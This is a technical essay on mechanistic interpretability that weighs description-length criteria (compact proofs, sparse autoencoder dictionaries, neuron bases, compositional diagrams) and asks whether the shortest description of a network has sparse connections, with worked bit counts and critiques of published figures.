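In a compact proof, errors in the explanation lower the accuracy that the proof can guarantee. Wherever the explanation doesn't specify a value, the prover has to assume the one that would reduce accuracy most. This is much stricter than a limit on average error, which an SAE can meet while failing badly on a few inputs. But length and tightness have no common unit, so the method provides no way to choose between a guarantee of 95% accuracy after 34 million operations and one of 70% after two million. It can only rule out proofs that are both longer and looser than another.

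Comparing proofs is sometimes enough to choose between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that had learned to combine the elements of a group, such as permutations, and found that a new account of them gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier accounts did. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a test for explanations found by other means, one that rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

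Gross and colleagues also found signs that the quality of the guarantee depends on how faithful the explanation is. Some proofs replace the model's table of attention scores with its largest rank-one piece, about 620 times the size of the next. In models where this piece dominated more, proofs of the same length gave better guarantees. The relation was loose, accounting for about 41% of the variation in the group of proofs where it was clearest. Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding had worse guarantees, because each further simplification loses some information.

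### Errors without structure

The hardest problem for compact proofs is small errors that follow no pattern. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. A rank-one approximation of the whole table, or of any one of the matrices, causes little error. But if the prover approximates each matrix separately, the leftover errors multiply in ways that the explanation doesn't describe. The worst-case error is then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee useless.

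Ten thousand independent errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 100, because most cancel. Without a proof that they cancel, the only safe bound is 10,000. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up across a network's layers.

Knowing how two parts of the model interact can greatly strengthen a proof's guarantee. If both parts depend on the same number, taking the worst case of each separately may require that number to have two different values at once. The 70.2% proof partly avoids this by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other. Without that step, a proof of about the same length guarantees only 34.9%.

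ARC concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are 0, although everyone expects it. ARC prefers to assume that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a relation, and then to revise the estimate. For the networks that find the largest number, an explanation of this kind gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But an estimate can be wrong if nobody has noticed the structure that matters.

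ARC has since moved away from short explanations. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as running random inputs would with the same compute. The explanation can be about as large as the network and just as unreadable, since an algorithm will use it. To prevent the explanation from simply stating the average, ARC requires the same explanation to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. This standard still limits the explanation's length but gives no credit for being shorter than the limit.

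The main result so far concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the averages of the activations, and the relations between them, change from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this beat sampling over a wide range of compute budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Every neuron in these networks connects to every neuron in the next layer. The method works because the weights have no further structure to explain. Trained networks do have such structure, and extending the method to them is still an open problem.

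### Compositional interpretability

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from the parts of a network instead of its accuracy. They describe a network both as a diagram of boxes joined by wires and as the functions that the boxes compute. An explanation gives each box one meaning based on its place in the diagram, such as "recognises the animal", and another based on what its function does, and the two meanings must agree.

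Each version avoids a weakness of the other. An explanation based only on behaviour would be the same for two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways. If it were based only on the diagram, it could give a box a label unrelated to its function.

To choose among the explanations that pass this test, Gauderis and colleagues write down a two-part code:

L(network's behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour given the explanation).

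They call the first term complexity. The second is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation, so they treat it as a measure of faithfulness. They prefer to minimise complexity while keeping the error below a chosen tolerance, rather than minimise the sum of the two terms, because the network's weights are known exactly and there is no noise in the data to guard against.

This brings back the fixed tolerance of Ayonrinde and colleagues but applies it to every part, so a reader must be able to rebuild the function of each box from its explanation to within ε. An explanation that gets the right outputs by the wrong steps would fail.

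Gauderis and colleagues say that rebuilding the parts necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if the parts are rebuilt exactly, but if each is rebuilt only to within a tolerance, the errors can grow. If each layer can double the error it receives and add up to ε of its own, the error bound after ten layers is 1,023ε. The same problem weakens compact proofs. A tolerance on each part doesn't solve it, so one would also have to check the whole network's output.

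The procedure for improving an explanation is called compressive refinement. It means redrawing the diagram so that the network computes the same function but the diagram and its parts take fewer bits. Gauderis and colleagues illustrate this with a small made-up classifier that has 64 inputs and recognises two animals and two colours. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire:

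| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box for everything | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Separate animal and colour boxes that share an earlier box | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| The same, but the colour box no longer reads the shared box | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

The last step removes one wire and eight weights, which saves 80 bits. This is allowed only because the colour box wasn't really using the input from that wire. A code that gave short codewords to zero weights would already have saved many of those bits without removing the wire.

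### When does compression help the reader?

A shorter diagram might still be harder for a person to follow. Gauderis and colleagues therefore add a term for interpretation, the number of bits needed to connect the parts to concepts that the reader already has. They prove that

L(explanation) ≤ L(wiring) + L(parts) + L(interpretation).

Under the parsimony criterion of Gauderis and colleagues, a refinement lowers the right-hand side exactly when it saves at least as many bits on wiring and parts as it adds for interpretation. This follows directly from the definition of the total. It is difficult to know whether the condition holds, because the interpretation term depends on the reader and they don't measure it.

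They offer one way to guarantee the condition, which is to require that the code for diagrams never give a shorter length to a decomposition that is harder to interpret. Compressing the diagram then can't increase the interpretation term, so the total must fall. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because checking that a code has this property requires knowing how hard the decompositions are to interpret.

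Ordinary codes don't have this property in general. They can favour the nonlinear decoders that Ayonrinde and colleagues ruled out, or a joint latent for two unrelated concepts. Gauderis and colleagues mention the nonlinear case and say that the code in their own example lacks the property. The property is much more plausible for small changes that keep the same kinds of parts. For instance, removing an unused wire gives the reader less to follow without adding anything new to learn.

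They justify the hope that such codes exist with explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system. Their theorems don't depend on it. Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that understandable explanations exist, and the shortest description in a given code might not be one of them.

The criterion guarantees a shorter route to an explanation through the diagram, but not a shorter explanation. The total is only an upper limit on the explanation's length, so if it falls from 100 bits to 90, the shortest explanation could still grow from 60 to 80. The framework has not yet been tested on a trained network, where both terms would be much harder to estimate than in the classifier.

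### What this implies for sparse connections

Of these approaches, compositional interpretability favors sparse connections most directly, since every wire adds bits. Gauderis and colleagues also cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into a manageable number of small functions, each with only a few inputs. Sparse diagrams of these functions are therefore possible, but they may still be hard to read. A large circuit of logic gates is one such diagram, and most people would find it no easier to understand than the original network.

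In compact proofs, the preference comes from interactions between latents. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) derives a proof from a crosscoder, an SAE variant whose latents reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. If only one latent affects a neuron, the prover can work out its effect separately. If several do, the neuron's nonlinear function mixes their effects, and the proof needs an error term for the mixing. The paper turns this term into a training penalty on every latent contribution to a neuron except the largest.

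On a language model with 33 million parameters, the penalty raised the largest latent's average share of the input to a neuron from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In one layer, keeping only the largest latent at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. This is a reason for sparse connections that doesn't depend on how many bits it takes to name an edge. But the largest latent can differ from one input to the next, so the result isn't a single sparse graph, and the proof still gives no useful guarantee about the model as a whole.

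A dense layer can also have a short proof. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Its 512 neurons are densely connected, and earlier work had described what they compute only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve. Its effects on the 59 possible answers nearly follow a cosine wave, so a frequency, an angle and a scale describe most of what would otherwise take 59 numbers.

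This explanation makes it possible to bound the layer's error without running every input. The bounds were 48% to 70% of the size of the integral, while the actual error was 3% to 5%, so the explanation leaves much of the layer's accuracy unexplained. Even so, the regularity of the connections shortened the proof, although their number stayed the same.

Under surprise accounting, sparse connections can even add many bits to an explanation. In the network with 10 weights, ARC counted about 11 bits for each pair of slopes that agreed to one part in 2,048. By the same reasoning, finding that a weight is zero to that precision would add about 11 bits if the reader had expected an ordinary weight. Pointing out the zero lowers the total surprise only if it makes the network's behaviour less surprising by more than that. If the network was trained to have mostly zero weights, the reader would expect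 zeros, so each one would add very few bits.

ARC's attempt to explain the network with 432 weights shows why sparsity is still attractive in practice. ARC could say what five of the network's 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, because those neurons have few strong connections. ARC couldn't explain the other 11, most of which are more densely connected. They may have a short explanation of the kind Yip and colleagues found, but nobody has found it yet.

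## Dictionary size against cost per input

A larger dictionary usually shortens the description of each input, because one specialised entry can replace several general ones. But the dictionary also needs a longer description, and researchers often leave its length out of the total. That is reasonable if millions of inputs share the dictionary, or if the receiver already has it. Otherwise, counting the dictionary can change which explanation is shortest.

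### The GPT-2 comparison

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with three ways of sending the activations at layer 8 of GPT-2. They count L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits per token, with B = 7 bits for each strength and log₂ D bits for each feature's index, and exclude the dictionary. Besides the SAE, they consider two extremes. One is to send the 768 raw activations, which need no indices. The other is a lookup table with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, which has an L0 of 1 and a *D* of 50,257¹²⁸, where 50,257 is the size of GPT-2's vocabulary.

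| Code | Published bits per token | Bits by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents, 65 active | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations, 768 × 7 | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| Lookup table, 7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257 | 13,993 | 2,006 |

Naming an entry in the table takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. The published figure is 7 times this number, so the calculation multiplied where the formula adds. (The raw activations should cost slightly more, 6,144 bits, because 7 bits are enough for the SAE's strengths only because those are never negative.)

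The correction moves the lookup table from the longest of the three codes to the second shortest. In the published figures it is ten times as long as the SAE's code. After the correction it is only 43% longer than the SAE's code and much shorter than the raw activations, and unlike the SAE, it reproduces the activations exactly.

A better code shortens the lookup table's descriptions further. GPT-2's activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the entry for the tenth position can be identified by ten tokens instead of 128. A sender who has already sent the first nine only has to add the tenth, which takes 15.6 bits. This makes the lookup table's description 90 times shorter than the SAE's. It can be this short because a receiver who already has a table of GPT-2's activations for every possible text needs only the text to look them up.

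Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude from the comparison that SAEs should be sparse, but not too sparse. The conclusion is right, but the description length per input doesn't support it, because extreme sparsity does worse only when the bits needed to send the table are also counted.

### Charging for the dictionary

The SAE's dictionary consists of 25,000 vectors of 768 numbers. At 8 bits per number it takes about 154 million bits, and its cost per token depends on how many tokens share it:

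| Tokens | Dictionary, bits per token | Total, bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 153,600 | 155,005 |
| 1 million | 154 | 1,559 |
| 1 billion | 0.15 | 1,405 |

The SAE's code becomes shorter than the raw activations after about 39,000 tokens. After 11 million tokens, the dictionary adds less than 1% to the number of bits needed to encode the latents.

A lookup table never reaches that point. If a table lists only the activations that occur in a dataset of a billion tokens, naming an entry takes 30 bits when the receiver already has the table. If the sender has to transmit the table, each entry adds 6,144 bits and describes only one token, so the total is about 6,174 bits per token. A larger dataset doesn't help, because the table grows with it.

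Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the decoder out of the description length because the decoder's length doesn't grow with the dataset. This is reasonable when the dictionary has a fixed size and the dataset is large enough, but not when the dictionary grows with the data, which a preference for low L0 leads to.

Leaving out the dictionary is also doubtful in the experiment on handwritten digits, where the selection procedure counts only the latents. The MNIST training set has only 60,000 images, each with 784 pixels. At 8 bits per pixel, every dictionary entry adds about 0.1 bits to the description of each image, so 1,000 entries add about 105 bits and 10,000 add over 1,000. Including the dictionary would move the minimum description length towards fewer, more general strokes, though how far depends on how flat the minimum is.

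The same accounting applies to smaller changes. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary to 50,000 latents adds one bit to every latent's name, so L0 has to fall from 65 to 62 before a token's description gets any shorter. If L0 falls to 60, each token saves 48 bits, and after 3.2 million tokens the savings equal the bits needed to describe the extra entries. The change is therefore worth making for a dataset of a billion tokens but not for one of a hundred thousand.

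For a single token, the SAE doesn't compress the vector. A receiver without the dictionary needs the 65 active entries to rebuild it, and those entries take about 399,000 bits, while the raw vector takes 6,144.

### Two receivers at once

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* deals with both situations in one formula. Several of VPD's rank-one pieces may belong to one mechanism, so the paper proposes a way of grouping them into larger components. For *k* groups, the cost is

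L = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of token positions at which group *i* is causally important and rᵢ is its rank, the number of pieces in it. A group counts as important wherever any of its pieces is.

The two terms measure messages to different receivers. The first receiver gets descriptions of a whole dataset. The sender transmits the components once, then sends log₂ *k* bits each time one is used. The paper treats the initial transmission as negligible for a large enough dataset. The second receiver gets a description of a single input and doesn't have the dictionary, so the message's length is proportional to the rank. The setting α determines the weight on the second message.

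The paper gives different reasons for keeping the lists of names short and the matrices small. Short lists should make it easier to combine explanations of many inputs into one, because the same components recur. Small matrices should make it easier to follow the computation on one input.

Merging two groups helps the first receiver and hurts the second. Suppose two rank-one pieces are each important at *s* positions, and a fraction *co* of the positions that use one also use the other. Separately they cost

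2s (log₂ k + α).

The merged group is important wherever at least one piece is, which is at s(2 − co) positions, and it has rank two. It therefore costs

s (2 − co)(log₂ k + 2α),

if *k* is large enough that losing one group hardly changes log₂ *k*. Subtracting the first expression from the second gives s[2α(1 − co) − co log₂ k]. Merging shortens the description when this is negative, or

α < [co / (1 − co)] × (log₂ k) / 2.

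The paper states this rule, but the rule doesn't follow from its printed formula for how a merge changes the number of bits. That formula counts only the positions where both groups are important. It leaves out the positions that need only one of them, so every merge would seem to save bits.

With 10,000 groups, (log₂ k)/2 is 6.64. The table shows the rule's limits on α, and the bits for two pieces that are each important at 100 positions, with α set to 10:

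| Overlap, *co* | Merge if α is below | Bits if separate | Bits if merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 4,658 | 6,325 |
| 0.5 | 6.64 | 4,658 | 4,993 |
| 0.9 | 59.8 | 4,658 | 3,662 |

The formula does not determine α. If α measured bits, it would have to cover the 1,536 to 3,840 numbers in each rank-one piece of the paper's language model. Even at one bit per number, merging two pieces would then be worthwhile only if they occurred together more than 99.5% of the time. Any smaller α reflects how much a researcher cares about each receiver, and the resulting total is not the length of any message anyone could send.

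The rule also omits a saving that the full cost includes. Removing one group slightly shortens the names of all the others. With 10,000 groups this saves only 0.00014 bits per name, but it applies to every name in the message, so the total saving is 1.44 bits for each position at which an average group is important. For two pieces of average frequency the effect is modest. At an overlap of one half, it raises the limit on α from 6.6 to 8.1. For rare pieces the saving can dominate. Two pieces each 100 times rarer than average should merge whenever α is below about 72, even if they never occur together. In the paper's language model, such a piece would be important at roughly one position in 5,000.

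This happens because the code gives every group a name of the same length, so a rarely used group takes up as much of the list as a common one. If rare groups had longer names, two unrelated pieces would merge only for α below 1.

The paper's algorithm starts with each piece in its own group and merges pairs of groups until one is left. It usually picks at random among the merges that give the shortest description lengths, because always taking the shortest could keep it from finding a better grouping. It then returns to the point where merging stopped reducing the description length. The team rarely used the resulting groups because most pieces were interpretable on their own, so there is little evidence yet on whether the groups correspond to mechanisms.

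Leaving out the dictionary's description length doesn't matter here, because grouping the pieces doesn't change the numbers in them. It would matter when deciding how many pieces to have. VPD began with 38,912 pieces, which contain about 121 million numbers, over four times as many as the matrices they came from.

A larger dictionary is worth its extra length only if the new entries describe something new. The paper tested this by matching the output directions of a small dictionary with those of a larger one. In a transcoder dictionary of about 4,000 entries, 57% of the latents had more than one close match in a dictionary eight times the size, a sign of feature splitting. Only 2.7% of VPD's components did after a similar increase. But VPD's components also match poorly between training runs that differ only in the random seed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for their best matches,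 compared with 0.81 for transcoders. A match in the splitting test required a similarity above 0.5, so many of VPD's components may have had no match at all, which makes the 2.7% weak evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

### The dictionary a network already has

Each neuron in a transformer adds a fixed vector, given by its outgoing weights, multiplied by its activation. These vectors form a dictionary, and the output of a layer of neurons is exactly a sum of its scaled entries plus a constant. A receiver who already has the network needs no extra bits for this dictionary. Sending the 3,072 output vectors of one GPT-2 layer to a receiver without the network would take about 19 million bits, an eighth of what the SAE's dictionary takes.

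Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because neurons seemed unreadable and too many were active at once. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes SAEs for the 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that 82% of the latents had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. In random samples, the latents were also much easier to interpret than the neurons. The low correlations are partly due to training the SAEs on the model's running state, to which all the earlier layers contribute, so there is no reason for most latents to match one neuron.

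Later evidence on sparsity is more favourable to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They ranked the units by estimated influence on the choice, kept the top ones and held the rest at their average activations. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, which is about as sparse as circuits made of SAE latents.

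Previous comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways. They used the coordinates of a layer's output instead of the activations of its neurons, which makes circuits about 100 times as large, and they used a noisier estimate of influence. Arora and colleagues still consider the neuron circuits too large for a person to read easily. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found 257 influential neurons and hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions.

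A different comparison favours learned dictionaries. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. A task's circuit consisted of the units that were among the most influential on at least half of the examples. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, removing a circuit of latents did about as much damage to the task as removing a circuit of neurons, and was about as specific to that task. The circuits of latents were ten times smaller, however. The bit counts below follow from the sizes they report:

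| | SAE latents | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units to choose from | 425,984 | 239,616 |
| Units in an average circuit | 226 | 2,242 |
| Bits to name them, as an unordered set | about 2,800 | about 18,300 |
| Bits for the extra dictionary | 7.9 billion | 0 |

The dictionary contains nearly a billion numbers, more than a third as many as the model. Using latents saves about 15,500 bits per circuit, so it would take about half a million circuits to save as many bits as the dictionary takes to send. To describe six tasks, neurons give a much shorter message, unless the receiver already has the SAEs.

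The tenfold difference may also be an overestimate. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of units on each example, but for latents they counted only those whose activation differed between the example and an altered version of it. That left about 1,000 to 3,000 latents per example, against 24,000 neurons, so the neuron circuits were much larger from the start. They also kept the SAEs' reconstruction errors in place when they removed latents, and a sender would have to transmit those errors too. Arora and colleagues compared latents and neurons at equal performance, which is a fairer test of how many units are needed, but only on one kind of grammatical task.

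Most of the circuit changes from one example to the next, for both latents and neurons. Shared units made up on average 17% of an example's circuit for latents and 9% for neurons, and addition accounted for most of the difference. The sender therefore saves little by naming a task's circuit once. On the three tasks where Li and Subramani tried a dictionary four times as large, the shared part stayed about the same size or shrank slightly.

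### What the extra entries buy

Some latents in a learned dictionary closely match a single neuron in both their input and output directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such latents in 13 published transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). These latents are a minority of the dictionary, but in late layers they typically account for about half or more of all activations. They are much less common in early layers.

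The rest of the dictionary is less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of increasing size on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Making the dictionary 32 times larger, from 32,000 latents to a million, only roughly doubled the number of latents that also appeared in a second training run, from 9,800 to 22,000. The share of activations that came from these recurring latents fell from 30% to 14%.

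The additional entries shorten the descriptions of some inputs. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent and the neuron that best detected it. The text that activated the latent most strongly contained the phrase in 76% of cases, while the text that activated the neuron most strongly almost never did. A sender with the transcoder can therefore identify many of these phrases with one entry, while a sender limited to neurons has to list several.

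Which dictionary is more accurate depends on how the error is measured. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons and trained one linear map to correct the layer's output. This changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, but the transcoders were closer to the layer's actual output. Limiting the change in predictions therefore favours neurons, which need only one small matrix in addition to the network, while limiting the distance from the layer's output favours the transcoders' learned dictionary.

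### The argument for neurons in late 2026

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that networks don't need a second model to untangle them. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Many jobs that seem unrelated grew out of a single one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

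On this account, the network itself determines the dictionary size. In image models spanning a 300-fold range of sizes, Cammarata found that small networks have general neurons, such as one for cars, while larger networks have separate neurons for many kinds of car. Latents split in a similar way in larger SAEs, but these specialized neurons are part of the network, so they need no separate dictionary.

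In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to the network's state instead of what makes them fire. They describe a neuron that responds both to a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. If that holds generally, one set of meanings can cover the whole network, whereas separately trained SAEs need a new set for every layer.

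In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful without further training. They report that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A dictionary that adds nothing to the description length is still of limited use if every input needs a long list of entries. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured this on a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

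Other models need far more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models and counted the neurons that had to stay. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues used also looks less sparse when the count includes a group of neurons that is active on every token. Their rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

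Specifying which neurons to keep takes about 35,000 bits per token for the smallest Gemma 3 model and about a million for the largest, not counting the bits for their strengths. Using neurons avoids having to describe a separate dictionary, but on a large dataset that saving is small compared with the total bits spent on tokens. If a learned dictionary could achieve the same loss with a tenth of the bits, it would save 900,000 bits per token on the largest model. Even if the dictionary contained ten billion numbers at 8 bits each, the savings would exceed its size in under 90,000 tokens. None of these studies shows that a learned dictionary can do this, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's results give some reason to doubt it. Neurons may also require fewer than a million bits, because inneratom-ai set the weaker ones to zero without the kind of linear correction that made Shabalin and Piotrowski's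 pruned neurons competitive.

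## Whether the shortest description has sparse connections

In the two-layer example, a graph with few edges shortened the description of the latents, but this does not show that the shortest description has few edges. A denser graph could also have a short description if its weights followed a pattern, or it could predict the latents well enough to make up for its extra bits. The case for sparse connections starts from the fact that zeros take very few bits to describe.

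### Zeros are cheap

Suppose a sender has to transmit a table of weights at 8 bits each. Writing out the whole table takes 8 bits per entry, zeros included. The alternative is to send a mask, which marks the nonzero entries, followed by their values. If a share *p* of the weights is nonzero, this takes

H(p) + 8p bits per weight,

where H is the binary entropy.

| Share of weights that are nonzero | Bits per weight, mask and values |
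|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.27 |
| 50% | 5.00 |
| 90% | 7.67 |
| 99% | 8.001 |

The mask saves bits when fewer than about 98.9% of the weights are nonzero. A full table encodes all 256 possible values as if they were equally likely, which wastes bits if zero is much more common than the others.

The sender can also give the distance from each nonzero weight to the next. Hibshman, Sikdar and Weninger (2019) mention in *Towards Interpretable Graph Modeling with Vertex Replacement Grammars* that such gap encodings suit sparse matrices. When 5% of the weights are nonzero, a well-chosen gap code takes about 5.7 bits per nonzero weight, which gives the same total length as the mask.

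This argument holds wherever the nonzero weights are and whatever their values. If their positions and values are random, no other code gives a shorter description on average than the sparse one.

### Patterns can be cheaper than zeros

Trained weights may have other regularities, and some of them save more bits than zeros do. The following table compares six kinds of 100 by 100 matrix at 8 bits per number:

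| Matrix | Nonzero weights | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Symmetric about the diagonal | 10,000 | 40,400 |
| Only 16 different values | 10,000 | about 40,130 |
| 5% of weights nonzero | 500 | about 6,860 |
| Rank one | 10,000 | 1,600 |
| Each row is the row above, shifted by one place | 10,000 | 800 |

Two lists of 100 numbers determine all 10,000 entries of the rank-one matrix. A sparse matrix would need fewer than about 100 nonzero weights to have as short a description. Even a dense rank-four matrix takes 6,400 bits to describe, which is fewer than the sparse matrix with 5% of its weights nonzero.

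A rank-one layer passes on only one number per input, while a random matrix with 5% of its weights nonzero usually has a rank close to 100 and can pass on nearly 100 independent numbers. A low-rank matrix therefore can't replace a sparse one in a layer that must pass on many independent numbers. But the matrix of shifted rows usually has full rank, and it takes the fewest bits to describe.

A rank-one matrix can be redrawn as a sparse graph by adding a node between the inputs and outputs. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, every input connects to the new node, which connects to every output, so 200 edges replace 10,000. So low rank is evidence against sparse connections only if the explanation has to keep the original nodes.

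Hinton and van Camp listed three ways to limit the information in a network's weights: using fewer connections, forcing groups of weights to be identical, and rounding weights to a limited set of values. They also described a code that suits clusters of similar weights. If a few weights are near 1 and the rest are near 0, coding them with a single bell curve takes many bits. A mixture of two narrow bell curves, one centred at 0 and one at 1, gives both groups short codes. Training with this mixture pulls each weight towards a nearby cluster. Weights near 0 get short codes because many weights are there, and a cluster at any other value would get short codes for the same reason.

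When patterns of edges repeat, describing a graph as denser than it is can even save bits. Hibshman and colleagues' program looks for small groups of nodes that one rule can generate, and picks the rule that accounts for the most nodes per bit. If a group doesn't quite fit, the program adds or deletes edges until it does, and counts the bits needed to record each change. On synthetic graphs, it recovered the process that had generated them.

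For instance, suppose two consecutive layers each have a dictionary of 25,000 latents. Thirty latents in the first layer connect to 30 in the second, with five of the 900 possible edges missing. Listing the 895 edges individually takes about 26,000 bits. Naming the 60 latents, stating that each of the first 30 connects to each of the second 30, and listing the five exceptions takes about 930 bits.

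Dense activations can also have short descriptions. *Developing Population Codes By Minimizing Description Length* (Zemel and Hinton, 1993) trained a network with 100 hidden units on small images of a shape in different positions. Each hidden unit had a location on an imaginary plane, and training pushed the activations to form a smooth bump there. The description consists of the bump's centre and any differences between the bump and the actual activations. At 7 bits per number, the centre's two coordinates take 14 bits, while a list of all 100 activations takes 700. After training, each unit responded to shapes in one neighbourhood, and neighbouring units responded together.

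The resulting code is deliberately redundant. Zemel and Hinton explain that sending each unit's activation separately would have pushed training towards units that vary independently, because any overlap between units would waste bits. In a companion paper, Hinton and Zemel used description length to learn such independent units. The same principle produced opposite representations in the two papers because they used different codes. However, neither result settles whether the shortest description has sparse connections. The network with the bumps was fully connected between layers, and its objective left out the bits needed to describe the weights.

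A milder case comes from DINOv3, a large trained network in which Fel and colleagues found small blocks of directions. The best block size fell somewhat as the dictionary grew.

### A different code, a different dictionary

The choice between dictionaries can also depend on whether the sender codes latents separately or together. Take again two features that are each present on a tenth of inputs and occur together on 8%. With separate codes, Ayonrinde and colleagues prefer three exclusive latents, at 0.685 bits, to two overlapping ones, at 0.938. A joint code instead assigns one codeword to each of the four possible situations:

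- neither feature, with probability 0.88;
- only the first, with probability 0.02;
- only the second, with probability 0.02;
- both, with probability 0.08.

The entropy is 0.680 bits with either dictionary, because the three latents are a relabelling of the two and can be converted back without losing information. A joint code therefore removes the advantage of splitting, but the sender still has to send the extra dictionary entry. That entry takes 6,144 bits if the sender writes out all 768 numbers, or about 29 if the sender names the two entries that add up to it.

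A joint code for a dictionary of 25,000 on/off latents would need a codeword for each of 2^25,000 possible states, which is too many to list. In practice, a sender can use only some of the dependencies between latents and has to describe each one it uses to the receiver, for example as an edge in a graph.

The number of edges also depends on the dictionary. Suppose one latent in the next layer fires when the first feature is present, and another fires only when both features are. With a dictionary of two overlapping latents, the first downstream latent needs one edge and the second needs two. With three exclusive latents, the first downstream latent needs two edges, from "only the first" and "both", and the second needs one, from "both". A joint code for the features takes 0.680 bits with either dictionary, so which one has the simpler graph depends on what the network computes downstream.

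Sparse connections are easy to produce if the dictionary is left out of the count. The singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix, finds input and output directions that turn any 100 by 100 matrix, however dense, into 100 separate connections. A fully dense matrix loses 99% of its edges this way. But specifying the two sets of directions takes 9,900 numbers and the connection strengths take another 100, so the full description still contains 10,000 numbers, as many as the original matrix.

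### What universal codes settle

A natural response is to use a code that can express every pattern at once, such as a general-purpose programming language. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program in language A that prints *x*. The invariance theorem states that for any two such languages there is a constant *c* with

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every x.

This is because one can write an interpreter for A in B. Any program in A then runs in B with the interpreter placed in front of it, so K_B exceeds K_A by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument holds with A and B swapped. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives LISP and Python as an example of such a pair.

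The theorem places no general limit on the size of the constant, which in practice can be arbitrarily large, according to *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016). *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes that for any sequence, someone can design a machine on which that sequence has the shortest possible program. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts Kolmogorov's hope that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands.

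If Kolmogorov was right that the choice of universal language changes description lengths by only a few hundred bits, a universal code could settle some of the comparisons above. The rank-one matrix's description is about 5,260 bits shorter than the sparse one's, so a change of language would not reverse that result. But the circuit for closing quotation marks in the weight-sparse transformer took only about 117 bits for its connections and weights, so a change of language could easily outweigh any difference between that circuit and another of similar size.

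The theorem also concerns only the length of the shortest programs, and two programs of nearly equal length can have entirely different structures. Grünwald adds that no program can find the shortest description in every case.

Grünwald notes that for many families of models, two-part MDL with a fixed code for the models eventually selects the true source of the data as the amount of data grows. But this works because wrong models make worse predictions. If a sparse graph and a dense graph give identical predictions, two-part MDL picks the one that takes fewer bits to describe, however much data there is.

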